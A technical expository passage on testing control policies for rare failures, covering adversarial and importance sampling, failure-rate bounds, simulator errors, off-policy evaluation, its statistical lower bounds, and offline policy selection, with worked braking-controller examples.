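Choosing only the starting condition is inefficient if a collision depends on what happens later, such as another driver braking twice in quick succession. The tester can instead train an adversary, a policy that controls the disturbances at every step. Let π(a | s) be the natural probability of disturbance a in state s, Q(s, a) the probability of an eventual failure after it, and V(s) the failure probability beforehand. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the ideal adversary as

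q(a | s) = π(a | s) · Q(s, a)/V(s).

The adversary makes each disturbance more frequent in proportion to how much that disturbance raises the risk of failure. No square root appears because the adversary controls all the randomness in the episode. Once the disturbances are fixed, the policy either fails or does not, so the failure probability f is 0 or 1 and equals its own square root.

With this adversary, every episode would end in failure and carry a weight of exactly P, so a single episode would be enough to find P. But building the adversary requires knowing V, and V in the starting state is the failure probability that the tester wants to estimate. In practice, the tester learns Q and V approximately, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem with failure as the reward.

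In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained such an adversary to control the other car while the tested car turned left across its path. The true crash probability was 1.7 in a million. By the end of training, the adversary caused a crash in 75 per cent of episodes, and the estimates settled after about 1,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed 1.76 million episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one crash.

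However, the estimates from five repetitions averaged 2.8 in a million with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, so the error in a single estimate could easily be larger than the crash probability itself. The tested car also followed a simple fixed rule. In a small grid world with a learned agent that failed about 4 times in 1,000, the method needed 552 episodes, while random testing needed 19,306.

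Some failures come from the policy's random choices rather than from its surroundings. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, build a proposal distribution for these failures by changing the weights of the tested neural network until the rare event becomes more common. Their training objective also limits the estimate's instability. They tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events whose probabilities they had estimated independently, some as low as one in a billion. The method applies importance sampling to models much larger than a humanoid's controller, but it covers only the randomness in the model's output.

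### Precise estimates that are too low

An adversary or a proposal that concentrates on one kind of failure can give a precise estimate that is far too low. Suppose the braking controller's error in measuring distance is normally distributed, and the controller collides whenever the error is more than 4 standard deviations in either direction. The collision probability is 63 in a million. An engineer who has seen only the positive errors centres the proposal on +4 standard deviations. About half the trials end in a collision, and the estimate settles at 32 in a million with a small standard error.

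This estimate is still unbiased. A single trial with an error of −4 or below would carry a weight of more than 26 billion, which on average makes up for all the trials without one. But the chance of such a trial is about 6 in 10¹⁶, so the engineer will almost certainly never see one, and nothing in the results will look suspicious.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result and shows it in experiments. On a problem with two failure regions, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50 per cent too low, while its estimated relative error was often below 5 per cent. Splitting gave estimates 30 to 40 per cent too low. The cross-entropy method did well with a mixture of two normal distributions, but choosing two requires knowing roughly how many failure regions there are. Xu and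 colleagues saw the same problem in the left-turn task, where their cross-entropy baseline caused crashes more often than the learned adversary did, yet estimated the crash probability to be close to zero.

This weakens one of Uesato and colleagues' arguments. They infer that their method samples all kinds of failure, because the variance of its estimates would be very large if it neglected one. But the variance measured in a particular test may be small even when the true variance is large. The agreement between their guided estimates and the results of 20 million random humanoid episodes is better evidence. However, an engineer who can run that many random episodes has little need for a guided estimate, and any other engineer has to assume that the method works as well on the new agent as it did on theirs.

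Several precautions make missing a failure region less likely. Uesato and colleagues designed the humanoid's predictor to give higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data, so that testing does not neglect unfamiliar conditions. They also suggest running a random test alongside the guided one, which at worst doubles the amount of testing, and using the random result if it contains several failures. Corso and colleagues learn several proposals at once. For an unstable pendulum, their method approximated the whole range of ways of falling, while adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure, concentrated on one. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses heavy-tailed proposals, which draw some cases far from their centre. On a problem with three failure regions, a light-tailed proposal missed the third and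 gave an estimate that was too low.

### Bounds on the failure rate

A tester can guard against such underestimates by computing an upper bound on the failure rate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, obtain one by mixing natural conditions into the proposal. If a share α of the trials comes from the suspected failure region and the rest from the natural distribution, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With half of the trials from each, W is 2. After N trials with weighted average Z and sample variance V, the failure probability is, with confidence 1 − β, at most

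Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

In a test of simulated cars that have to brake behind another vehicle, researchers first learned the approximate region of failure and then sampled it heavily. The gap between their bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of simulations, compared with roughly 1/√N for an ordinary bound based on counting failures.

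The bound is less useful when a policy has no known failures. The first two terms are then zero, and with W = 2 the last term falls to 1 in 100,000 only after about 1.7 million trials, almost six times as many as the zero-failure test needs. A sharper formula could reduce this number, but not below the number for the zero-failure test unless the engineer assumes something about where failures lie. If all approaches are divided into 100,000 groups that are equally likely in service, at least one group receives no more than 1 in 100,000 of the trials, however the engineer distributes them. If the controller always collides in that group and nowhere else, the directed test is no more likely to reveal the failure than a random test of the same length.

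Arief and colleagues make such an assumption explicit. They call a set of failures orthogonally monotone if making a failing case more extreme in any respect always produces another failure. If a car's failures on fast approaches and slippery roads fit this definition, one safe stop at 20 metres per second on a wet road proves that every slower approach on an equally good or better surface is safe. The engineer can then count every case not proven safe in this way as a failure. These cases include all the real failures, so an accurate estimate of their total probability is an upper bound on the real probability of failure.

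Their method uses a neural network to draw a simpler boundary around the possible failures, without counting any uncovered case as safe. It then centres part of the proposal on the most likely case in each region of this set. In a simulated car-following task, this needed 42 centres, compared with 5,644 for the rough boundary taken directly from the safe runs. They calculate that 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds of computing, would be enough to check a crash rate of 1 in 100 million with a relative error of around 1 per cent, whereas random testing would take 3.7 months.

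The car in that task used a well-known formula to keep its distance, and even it satisfied the assumption only approximately. A neural network that reads camera images may well violate the assumption. For example, it might recognise a pedestrian in darkness, when the headlights are on, but miss the same pedestrian at dusk. The bound would then include dusk among the safe conditions because the controller had passed a test at night, which seems harder.

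### When the simulator is wrong

Most directed tests take place in simulation, where a tester can easily create any condition. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that the resulting failure probability is meaningful only if the simulator's distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour can be estimated well. They learned this distribution from recordings of motorway traffic. If collisions happen only when there are leaves on the road, and leaves appear a third as often in the simulator as in reality, the estimated rate will be a third of the true one, however many runs the tester adds. The engineer can easily correct this error by recomputing the weights for the old runs with the corrected probabilities, provided that the proposal distribution covered the relevant conditions.

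Errors in a simulator's physics are harder to repair because they change the outcomes. Dietrich and colleagues deliberately built such an error into their braking test. They computed the set of supposedly safe starting conditions for a car that can brake at 8 m/s², then tested it with cars that could manage only 3 m/s². From 20 m/s, a car needs 25 metres to stop at the higher rate and 67 metres at the lower. A simulator with the stronger brakes would show no collision with an obstacle 50 metres away, however many times it was run, and an adversary trained in it could not find one either.

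The accuracy checks in these studies do not address this problem. Uesato et al. and O'Kelly et al. each compared their estimates with long random tests in the same simulator that produced them, so the simulator's errors affected both the estimates and the tests.

Such errors affect a search for individual failures less than an estimate of the failure rate. O'Kelly and colleagues note that their method can still find dangerous situations efficiently when the assumed traffic distribution is wrong. An engineer can restage a simulated collision on the test track, and if the real car stops in time, the false alarm has taken only one test run. Failures that the simulator cannot produce are the greater danger. If it does not model low sun shining into the camera, neither a failure predictor nor an adversary can find the failures this causes, so the engineer has to think of that condition.

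## Evaluating a policy from recorded data

Random and directed tests both involve running the new controller, at least in a simulator. An operator who has no accurate simulator and will not run an unproven controller near traffic has to rely on off-policy evaluation, which uses records of approaches that another policy drove. The number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, and in the worst case evaluating a policy is as hard as finding one.

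### Reweighting whole episodes

The simplest method is importance sampling, applied to the actions instead of the starting conditions. If the new policy π would produce some episode twice as often as the behaviour policy b did, that episode should count twice. The weight of an episode τ is therefore Pr_π(τ)/Pr_b(τ). The starting and transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel, and the weight is

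w(τ) = [π(a₀ | s₀)/b(a₀ | s₀)] · [π(a₁ | s₁)/b(a₁ | s₁)] · … · [π(a₁₉ | s₁₉)/b(a₁₉ | s₁₉)].

The average of w(τ)·G(τ) over the records is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value, because

E_b[w·G] = Σ Pr_b(τ) · (Pr_π(τ)/Pr_b(τ)) · G(τ) = Σ Pr_π(τ) · G(τ) = J(π).

The evaluator needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities but not a model of the road. The behaviour policy must also have sometimes taken every action the new policy would take. The state doesn't have to be Markov. For example, the estimate is still valid if brake temperature wasn't recorded, as long as neither policy had access to it.

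Suppose that the behaviour policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin at every decision, and that the new braking controller is deterministic. Each ratio is 2 if the recorded action matches the new controller's choice and 0 if it does not. A record in which all 20 decisions match gets a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and every other record gets a weight of 0. A full match happens on average once in 1,048,576 episodes, so with 10,000 records the estimate has about a 99 per cent chance of being 0. Most of the remaining cases have one matching record. If its return is 0.9, the estimate is about 94, although the maximum possible return is 1.

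If the new controller's returns have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, 100 test runs give a standard error of 0.01. Reaching the same standard error from recorded data takes 8.6 billion records if the behaviour policy chose each action by coin toss. If it instead chose the new controller's action with a probability of 0.95 at every decision, about 14,800 records are enough, because 36 per cent of them match the new controller's actions in full. But with 100 decisions per episode instead of 20, the number needed rises to 1.4 million. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the variance of importance sampling easily grows exponentially with the horizon.

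*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) points out that most weights are close to zero, which lowers the estimate, and that underestimating is the preferable error in a lower bound on performance. Underestimating a collision probability, however, is dangerous. With 10,000 coin-toss records, the estimated collision rate will almost certainly be zero, whether the controller never collides or always does.

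### Weighting step by step

An action cannot affect rewards that came before it. Per-step importance sampling uses this by multiplying each reward only by the ratios up to that decision:

r₀ρ₀ + γr₁ρ₀ρ₁ + γ²r₂ρ₀ρ₁ρ₂ + …, where ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ)/b(aₜ | sₜ).

The estimate stays unbiased, and early rewards are not multiplied by the largest weights. If every decision earned 0.05, for a total return of 1, this weighting would cut the variance of the coin-toss estimate by a factor of about 67. It reduces the variance much less in the braking example, because nearly all of the reward depends on how the approach ends.

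Another variant divides the weighted sum of returns by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. In the coin-toss example, this means averaging the returns of the matching records and ignoring the rest. One match then gives an estimate of about 0.9 instead of 94, and 100 matches, which take about 105 million records, give a standard error of 0.01. However, this variant introduces some bias. With a single record, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that record's return, which reflects the behaviour policy more than the new one. The bias disappears as records accumulate. Jiang and Li describe the per-step version of this estimator as the most practical in the family.

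### Learning the values instead

Fitted Q evaluation avoids products of ratios altogether. It works backwards through the episode. At the last decision, the evaluator fits a function q₁₉(s, a) to the recorded rewards. At the decision before, it fits q₁₈(s, a) to

r + q₁₉(s′, π(s′)),

the recorded reward plus the fitted value of what the new controller would do in the recorded next state. After 20 such regressions, q₀ gives the estimated value of the whole policy.

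The method joins pieces of different records, so no single record has to match the new controller throughout. Suppose there are 500 combinations of speed and distance. With two actions, that makes 1,000 state-action pairs, and 10,000 records contain 200,000 decisions. If the decisions are spread evenly across the pairs, each pair appears 200 times, even though probably no record matches the controller in full.

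Joining pieces is valid only if the state contains everything that matters. If the recorded drivers braked gently and the new controller brakes hard, its brakes will run hotter than any in the records, and a function of speed and distance cannot represent the difference. The functions must also be flexible enough to fit the true values. When these assumptions fail, the estimate is biased, and adding more records does not remove the bias. Jiang and Li consider such estimates hard to trust because the size of the bias generally cannot be estimated from the data.

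Their doubly robust estimator combines both approaches. It starts from a fitted function q and its average v(s) over the new policy's actions, and uses the weights only to correct the errors of q. Working backwards from D₂₀ = 0, it computes

Dₜ = v(sₜ) + ρₜ · (rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − q(sₜ, aₜ)).

On average over the recorded actions, ρₜ·q(sₜ, aₜ) equals v(sₜ), so the two terms cancel even when q is wrong. The estimate is therefore unbiased if the behaviour probabilities are correct and q is estimated from separate data. When q is accurate, the expression in brackets is small, so large weights multiply small numbers.

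Jiang and Li tested the estimator on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to climb a hill. Their 5,000 recorded episodes came from a policy that chose among three actions at random, and they evaluated four target policies that resembled it to varying degrees. With its best split of the data, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than both kinds of per-step importance sampling for all four. On a sailing problem, per-step importance sampling with normalised weights did equally well for two of the four target policies. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, blend a weighted doubly robust estimate with a purely model-based one, accepting a little bias to reduce variance. In their simulations, the blended estimate's mean squared error was often orders of magnitude smaller than that of earlier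 methods.

Even a perfect q removes only the variance from the behaviour policy's choice of actions. The environment's randomness remains, and the weights still multiply it. If the braking controller's standard deviation of 0.1 arises entirely after the last decision, for instance from the grip of the road, the doubly robust estimator with a perfect q needs 105 million coin-toss records for a standard error of 0.01, as many as it takes to collect 100 full matches. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can do better when nothing is known about the problem's structure, so that every history of decisions and observations counts as its own state. Fitted Q evaluation needs fewer records only because it assumes that different histories lead to the same states.

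### What the records do not contain

Suppose the recorded drivers always began to brake at least 30 metres from the obstacle, while the new controller waits until 20 metres. The controller's value is 0.9 on a road surface where cars can stop within 20 metres, and 0 on one where they cannot. If cars can stop within 30 metres on both surfaces, the records look the same for both. Any estimator therefore gives the same answer for both surfaces and is wrong by at least 0.45 for one of them.

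Theorists measure this problem with a concentrability coefficient, C. For every state and action, they divide the probability that a policy reaches the pair at a given step by the probability that the records contain it at that step, and C is the largest such ratio. In the example, C is infinite. If the recorded drivers had waited until 20 metres once in 10,000 approaches, C would be at least 10,000, and a file of 100,000 approaches would contain about ten in which they waited that long. Only new data or an added assumption can make up for the missing records. The evaluator might use the physics of braking to predict the stop from 20 metres, but the accuracy of the evaluation would then depend on the accuracy of that prediction.

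Rare failures are hard to measure even with good coverage. An evaluator who keeps only the fully matching records has, in effect, a sample of the new controller's own approaches, and the zero-failure test needs 299,572 such approaches without a collision. Getting that many takes about 836,000 records if the behaviour policy agrees with the new controller 95 per cent of the time at each decision, and 314 billion if it chooses each action by coin toss.

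### Lower bounds for linear values

Fitted values avoid the exponential growth when their assumptions hold, so the next question is how weak those assumptions can be. A common assumption is that action values are linear, meaning that Q(s, a) is a weighted sum of d known features. In ordinary regression, linearity and records that vary in every feature are enough for accurate predictions everywhere.

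Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that any estimator can need on the order of (d/2)^H records to evaluate a policy, where d is the number of features and H is the number of decisions in a series. This holds even when the action values of every policy are linear in the features and the records cover all features equally well.

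Each step of the problem has d/2 ordinary states and one hub. The hub's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by √(d/2). Because values are linear in the features, the hub's value is √(d/2) times the ordinary states' average value. One of the two actions in each ordinary state leads to the next step's hub, so values grow by a factor of √(d/2) with every step back from the end. The new policy starts in a hub, but the records contain only ordinary states. In those states, the only informative rewards come at the last step. They are either +1 or −1, and their mean is zero or very slightly positive.

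With d = 8 and 20 decisions, the slightly positive mean is about one millionth. The policy's value is 1 with that mean and 0 if the mean is zero, and distinguishing the two cases takes on the order of a trillion records. Fitted Q evaluation with linear functions is unbiased here, but it fails because every step back doubles the error from the last step, so its estimates vary too much to be useful.

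The same construction makes optimisation just as hard. Wang and colleagues add an initial choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the problem. To choose well, a learner must know whether the problem is worth 0 or 1. In large problems, evaluation needed far fewer samples than optimisation when a simulator was available, but under these assumptions it loses that advantage with recorded data.

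The proof depends on the records never containing a hub, which makes the concentrability coefficient infinite. It also doesn't apply to a policy close to the behaviour policy, which made the records and can be evaluated by averaging its returns. Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, find a similar pattern for discounted problems without a last decision. The number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, but it stays manageable when the new policy's distribution is close to that of the records.

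*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the number of records must grow at least like the cube root of the number of states, even when C is at most 16, the values are a weighted sum of only two features and the horizon is 3. Ignoring constants, that is about 100 records for a million states, but about ten billion when the states are black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, of which there are about 10³⁰.

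### Which assumptions are enough

That bound treats the data as separate transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Real records usually contain whole episodes. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, show that this makes a difference. Whole episodes reveal which states followed one another over several steps, and with good coverage and linear values for all policies, the number of records needed no longer depends on the number of states. They also collect the known results for whole episodes with good coverage:

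| Action values that the functions can represent | Evaluation | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Only those of the policy in question (for optimisation, the optimal policy) | Not enough | Not enough |
| Those of every policy, with linear functions | Enough, if the behaviour policy is known | Enough |
| Those of every policy, with functions of any kind | Not enough | Not enough |

"Enough" means that the number of records grows polynomially with the horizon, the number of features, C and the accuracy. Tkachuk and colleagues' bound is on the order of C⁵H⁷d³/ε² records for evaluation and C³H⁷d³/ε² for optimisation. With 20 decisions, 8 features, C = 2 (the best possible value with two actions) and an error of 1 on a total reward of up to 20, the bounds are about 21 trillion records for evaluation and 5 trillion for optimisation, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are upper bounds, so they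 do not prove that evaluation is the harder problem. In this result, evaluation also requires knowing the behaviour policy, so records of human drivers cannot be used unless someone first estimates how the drivers choose.

Fitted Q evaluation has a better guarantee under a stronger assumption called Bellman completeness. This assumption requires that, for any function in the class, the expected sum of the reward and that function's value at the next state is also in the class. The class must therefore contain the correct targets for wrong intermediate guesses as well as for the true values. Small errors then do not multiply from step to step. With completeness and good coverage, separate transitions are enough to evaluate the policy.

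The blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* explains why algorithms rely on this condition. An evaluator wants the function with the smallest Bellman error, the gap between a function's value and the expected reward plus next value. But each record shows only one next state, so squaring the gap in each record adds the next state's randomness to the error, and the evaluator may prefer a function that varies little over one that is correct. Two independent next states from the same situation would solve the problem, but a recorded driver passes through a situation only once.

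Completeness is also an odd assumption because adding a function to a complete class can make it incomplete. Replacing a small neural network with a larger one could therefore invalidate the guarantee. Realisability, meaning that the class contains the true values, still holds after such an addition, but theorists have shown that it is not enough for recorded data, even with good coverage. They do not yet know which conditions between realisability and completeness suffice for general function classes, or whether completeness is necessary when the learner can collect its own data.

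Some results replace one assumption with another. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) cites work by Xie and Jiang that does not require completeness but needs a stricter form of coverage. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) weights the regressions to avoid assuming completeness. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an error bound with a coverage number that the evaluator can compute from the records, but the bound still assumes that the values are linear.

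### A lower bound as a deployment test

An operator deciding whether to replace a controller may only need to know that the new controller's value is very probably higher than the current one's, which doesn't require an accurate estimate. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm based on this idea. The user chooses a minimum value and an error probability δ, and the algorithm either returns a policy or reports that it found none. The probability that it returns a policy whose value is below the minimum is at most δ.

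To avoid selection bias, their algorithm uses a fifth of the records to search for one promising candidate and the rest to test it. In the test, each record contributes its weighted return X = w·G, capped at some number c. Returns are not negative, so capping can only lower the average, and a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on J(π). If Y and V are the mean and sample variance of the capped values from n records, then with confidence 1 − δ

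J(π) ≥ Y − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

Without the cap, a single huge weight could make the last term useless. Thomas and colleagues choose c using a twentieth of the test records and compute the bound from the rest.

If the behaviour policy agrees with the braking controller 95 per cent of the time, no weight exceeds 2.8. With 10,000 records, an average of 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 0.865, so the controller can replace one whose value is 0.85. With 1,000 records, the bound is only about 0.77. With 10,000 coin-toss records, the bound is usually just below zero, so the operator learns nothing but doesn't deploy the controller by mistake.

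The inequality gives conservative bounds because it holds for any distribution of returns. Thomas and colleagues also tried a t-test and a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate the uncertainty. Both give tighter bounds but only approximate guarantees. On Mountain Car, the algorithm found a safe improvement using the inequality with 900 episodes, or 400 with a more careful search for the candidate policy. When it alternated between improving the policy and collecting new data, it needed as few as 50 episodes with the bootstrap. All methods wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6 per cent of the time, although the test allowed 5 per cent. They made no errors on a marketing problem built from a large company's data, but each curve there averages only ten trials.

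*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes giving a business manager the same kind of bound before a recommendation system goes live. Jiang and Li replaced importance sampling with their doubly robust estimator in such a test. On Mountain Car, the new version accepted good policies more readily. When they deliberately supplied bad candidates, it was about as safe as the importance sampling version with 5,000 episodes.

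All of these tests assume that the future resembles the records, and they evaluate the average return rather than the collision rate. A braking controller that earns 0.9 when it avoids a collision could collide in 1 approach out of 26 and still have a value of 0.865. Scoring each approach 1 if it ends without a collision would measure the collision rate, but the inequality then needs about 130 billion records to confirm the limit of 1 in 100,000, even if the controller never collides. Counting collisions in the fully matching records needs 836,000 records, because it avoids the random variation in the total weight.

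Operators may also care how much a controller's returns vary. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021) show how to bound this variance from recorded data. The spread of the weighted returns can't be used for this, because it can differ greatly from the spread of the controller's own returns. In the coin-toss example, the standard deviations are about 930 and 0.1 respectively. They instead apply importance sampling twice, since the variance depends on both the mean of the squared returns and the square of the mean return.

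### Looking at the data more than once

Records often keep arriving after a test, and an operator whose result was inconclusive will want to test again. If the operator runs an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level ten times, at even intervals as the records accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19 per cent.

A simple remedy is to divide the permitted error probability, δ, among the looks. If look k uses δ/(k(k + 1)), the total never exceeds δ, however many looks there are, so the resulting bounds form a basic confidence sequence. At the tenth look, with δ = 0.05, the main term of the bound is about 50 per cent wider than for a single planned test.

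Bongers has derived confidence sequences for off-policy evaluation that analysts can check after every new record. In his grid-world simulation, the probability that an ordinary interval had missed the true value at least once kept rising as records were added, while the same probability for the confidence sequence stayed within the permitted error. A hospital or operator could therefore stop collecting data under the old policy as soon as the evidence favours the new one. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only approximately and for large samples, and the full derivation was still unfinished in 2026. If the weights are very unequal, even a large dataset may contain too few informative records for the approximation to hold.

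### Choosing how to collect the data

If the operator can still influence how the data are collected, a well-chosen behaviour policy can make evaluation possible with fewer records than running the new policy itself. Suppose a controller brakes early in 9 approaches out of 10 and late in the other. Early braking earns a reward of 0.1 because it holds up traffic, and late braking earns 1, so the controller's value is 0.19. A behaviour policy that brakes late in 53 per cent of approaches makes every weighted return 0.19, so one record is enough to determine the value. But if late braking wears out the tyres, this policy wears them out about five times as fast.

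In *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and Zhang (2025) look for the behaviour policy with the lowest variance whose expected cost is at most (1 + ε) times the new policy's. Cost is a separate measure of harm, such as tyre wear. With ε = 0, the best permitted policy in the tyre example is the new policy itself, so the method saves nothing. If early braking were the costly action, the same change would reduce both variance and cost.

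For longer episodes, their method works backwards from the last decision and solves one such problem for each state. It learns the values it needs from existing records, which may come from several unknown policies. With exact values, estimates from the resulting policy never have a higher variance than estimates from running the new policy directly. In practice the values are themselves estimated, and Chen and colleagues recommend direct testing if there are too few records.

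They compared their method with direct testing and with an earlier method that ignores cost. On grid worlds with 1,000 and 27,000 states, their behaviour policy incurred about 15 per cent less cost per episode than the new policy, while the earlier method incurred about 60 per cent more. Their method matched the accuracy of direct testing at a total cost of 425, compared with 880 for the earlier method and 1,000 for direct testing. On five simulated robots, their method incurred 25 to 57 per cent less cost than direct testing.

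This constraint limits expected cost, so it doesn't rule out an occasional disaster during data collection. It also sets the limit relative to the new policy. Chen and colleagues explain that a fixed limit may leave no permitted behaviour policy, whereas running the new policy always meets a relative limit. But the relative limit is wrong for an operator who isn't allowed to run the new controller before evaluating it, because if that controller often collides, a behaviour policy that meets the constraint may collide just as often.

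## Choosing and learning policies from recorded data

Engineers can also train controllers on a file of recorded approaches. This usually yields many candidates, one for each combination of learning algorithm and settings, such as the number of training steps. Offline policy selection means choosing among these candidates from the records alone. The operator only needs to know which candidate is best, not how well it will perform, so selection might succeed where evaluation fails. In the worst case selection fails too, but a cautious learning algorithm can find a good policy in records that are too sparse to evaluate most others.

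### Turning an evaluator into a selector and back

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that selection and evaluation need almost the same number of records in the worst case. It is easy to show that accurate evaluation is enough for selection. If an evaluator estimates every candidate's value to within ε/2, the candidate with the highest estimate is within ε of the best. As in live testing, making all K estimates accurate at once only replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2K/δ) in a bound like Hoeffding's. For δ = 0.05, going from one candidate to 90 multiplies the number of records by only 2.2. Live tests would need that many episodes for each of the 90 controllers, whereas the same recorded data can be used to evaluate all of them.

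Less obviously, a reliable selector can also be used to estimate the value of a policy π. This requires adding a choice at the start of the problem, either to take a known payoff r and stop or to enter the problem and follow π. If the selector picks the payoff, π is worth at most about r, and if it picks π, π is worth at least about r. Liu and colleagues vary r by binary search to close in on the value of π. Wang and colleagues use the same initial choice, with r fixed at 0.5, to show that optimisation can be as hard as evaluation.

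For example, suppose values range from 0 to 100, the tolerance is 1, and π is worth 70. The first payoff is 50, and the selector picks π. The next is 75, halfway between 50 and 100, and the selector picks the payoff. The search continues with 62.5, 68.75, 71.88, 70.31 and 69.53. After these seven queries, the value must lie between 69.53 and 70.31, and the midpoint is off by 0.08.

The selector may make small errors. If it can return either candidate when their values differ by at most 0.6, the true value may lie up to 0.6 outside the final interval. The interval is 0.78 wide, so its midpoint is off by at most 0.99, which is within the tolerance. The proof by Liu and colleagues allows the selector an error of two thirds of the tolerance, which would require an eighth query here.

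None of the queries needs new data from the road, because the experimenter knows the outcomes of the added choice and can write those records by hand. The total error probability stays within δ if each of the seven queries fails with probability at most δ/7, which again adds only a logarithmic factor. If some selector worked on every problem with far fewer records than evaluation needs, this procedure would turn it into an evaluator that needs equally few, which the lower bounds for evaluation rule out.

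Selection can therefore need on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² recorded episodes, where A is the number of actions and H the number of decisions. This holds for any behaviour policy, because Liu and colleagues design the problem so that, in each state, only the action that policy takes least often keeps a reward possible. With two actions per decision, 20 decisions and ε = 0.1, that is about 52 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

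### When choosing is easier

These results describe the hardest problems. In other problems, choosing a policy can be much easier than evaluating one. Liu and colleagues give the example of candidates that all have the same value, where any choice is correct even if the records contain almost no information about that value.

Selection can also succeed when the candidates differ in value. Suppose two braking controllers behave identically on gravel, where both wait until 20 metres from the obstacle to brake, which no recorded driver did. They differ on asphalt, where records are plentiful. If 1 approach in 10 is on gravel and a good stop earns a reward of 0.9, the records leave up to 0.09 of each controller's value undetermined. That part is the same for both, so the asphalt records are enough to choose between them.

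### A test on Atari games

Liu and colleagues tested how selection works on ordinary data, using recorded play of two Atari games, Seaquest and Breakout. They trained 90 policies with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common algorithm for learning from records, though the settings in their appendix make only 60 combinations. The policies differed in the number of training steps and the strength of CQL's penalty on actions that the records do not support. They then estimated each policy's value by fitted Q evaluation on five sets of records and compared the estimates with the policies' true performance.

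Their measure was Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0. The correlation was 0.12 on Seaquest and 0.02 on Breakout. Ignoring ties, the estimates put 56 per cent of pairs in the right order on Seaquest and 51 per cent on Breakout, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. The coefficients seem to pool the five sets of records, so some of the ranking errors may come from differences between the sets. However, the data come from a standard benchmark for learning from records and were not chosen to make the task difficult.

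A ranking that is poor overall might still put the best policy first, so the study also measured how good the selected policy was. The researchers split a million recorded transitions in half, trained candidates on one half and selected among them with the other. A policy picked at random fell short of the best candidate by 40 to 70 per cent of the gap between the best and the worst, depending on the game and the set of candidates. Fitted Q evaluation, a method based on Bellman errors and a combination of the two all failed to beat random selection consistently.

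Fitted Q evaluation did much better on Cartpole and Acrobot, two small control problems, when it had about 1,000 episodes that covered every candidate policy well. Liu and colleagues collected those episodes by running a mixture of the candidate policies, so an operator who refuses to run unproven controllers near traffic would not have such records.

### Choosing by Bellman error

Many learning algorithms produce a function q of action values along with each policy, and the policy takes the action with the highest q. An engineer can pick the candidate whose q has the smallest Bellman error instead of evaluating the policies. Here, this error is the mean squared difference between the two sides of the optimality equation, which sets q(s, a) equal to the expected reward plus the highest value of q in the next state.

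Liu and colleagues remove the noise that random next states add to this error with a method called Identifiable BE Selection (IBES). For each record, they compute

d = r + max q(s′, ·) − q(s, a),

and train a second function g(s, a) to predict d. The estimated Bellman error is the average of 2gd − g². If g equals the expected value of d, this average equals the mean of g², and the noise drops out. Suppose that in some state d is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected violation is 0, so q is consistent there, but the average of d² is 1. A well-trained g returns 0, which gives the correct error of 0.

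Training g is ordinary regression with fixed targets, so the engineer can choose the size of its neural network by testing its predictions on held-out records. Fitted Q evaluation has no comparable way to choose its settings, which is a serious drawback when engineers aren't allowed to test them in the environment.

In return, selection by Bellman error needs stronger assumptions. The records must cover an optimal policy as well as all the candidates, and at least one candidate must have nearly optimal action values. The selected policy's loss is then at most

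2H√(C(ε₁ + ε₂)),

where C is the concentrability coefficient, ε₁ is the smallest Bellman error among the candidates and ε₂ is the error in estimating it. For 20 decisions and C = 2, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires ε₁ + ε₂ to be about 3 in a million, which corresponds to a typical violation of less than 0.002 per decision. More records reduce ε₂ but not ε₁.

A policy can also be optimal even if its q has a very large Bellman error. This happens, for example, when q is 100 times the optimal action values, which still ranks the actions correctly. However many records it has, the method would instead select the optimal values with some random noise added, even though these may rank actions wrongly.

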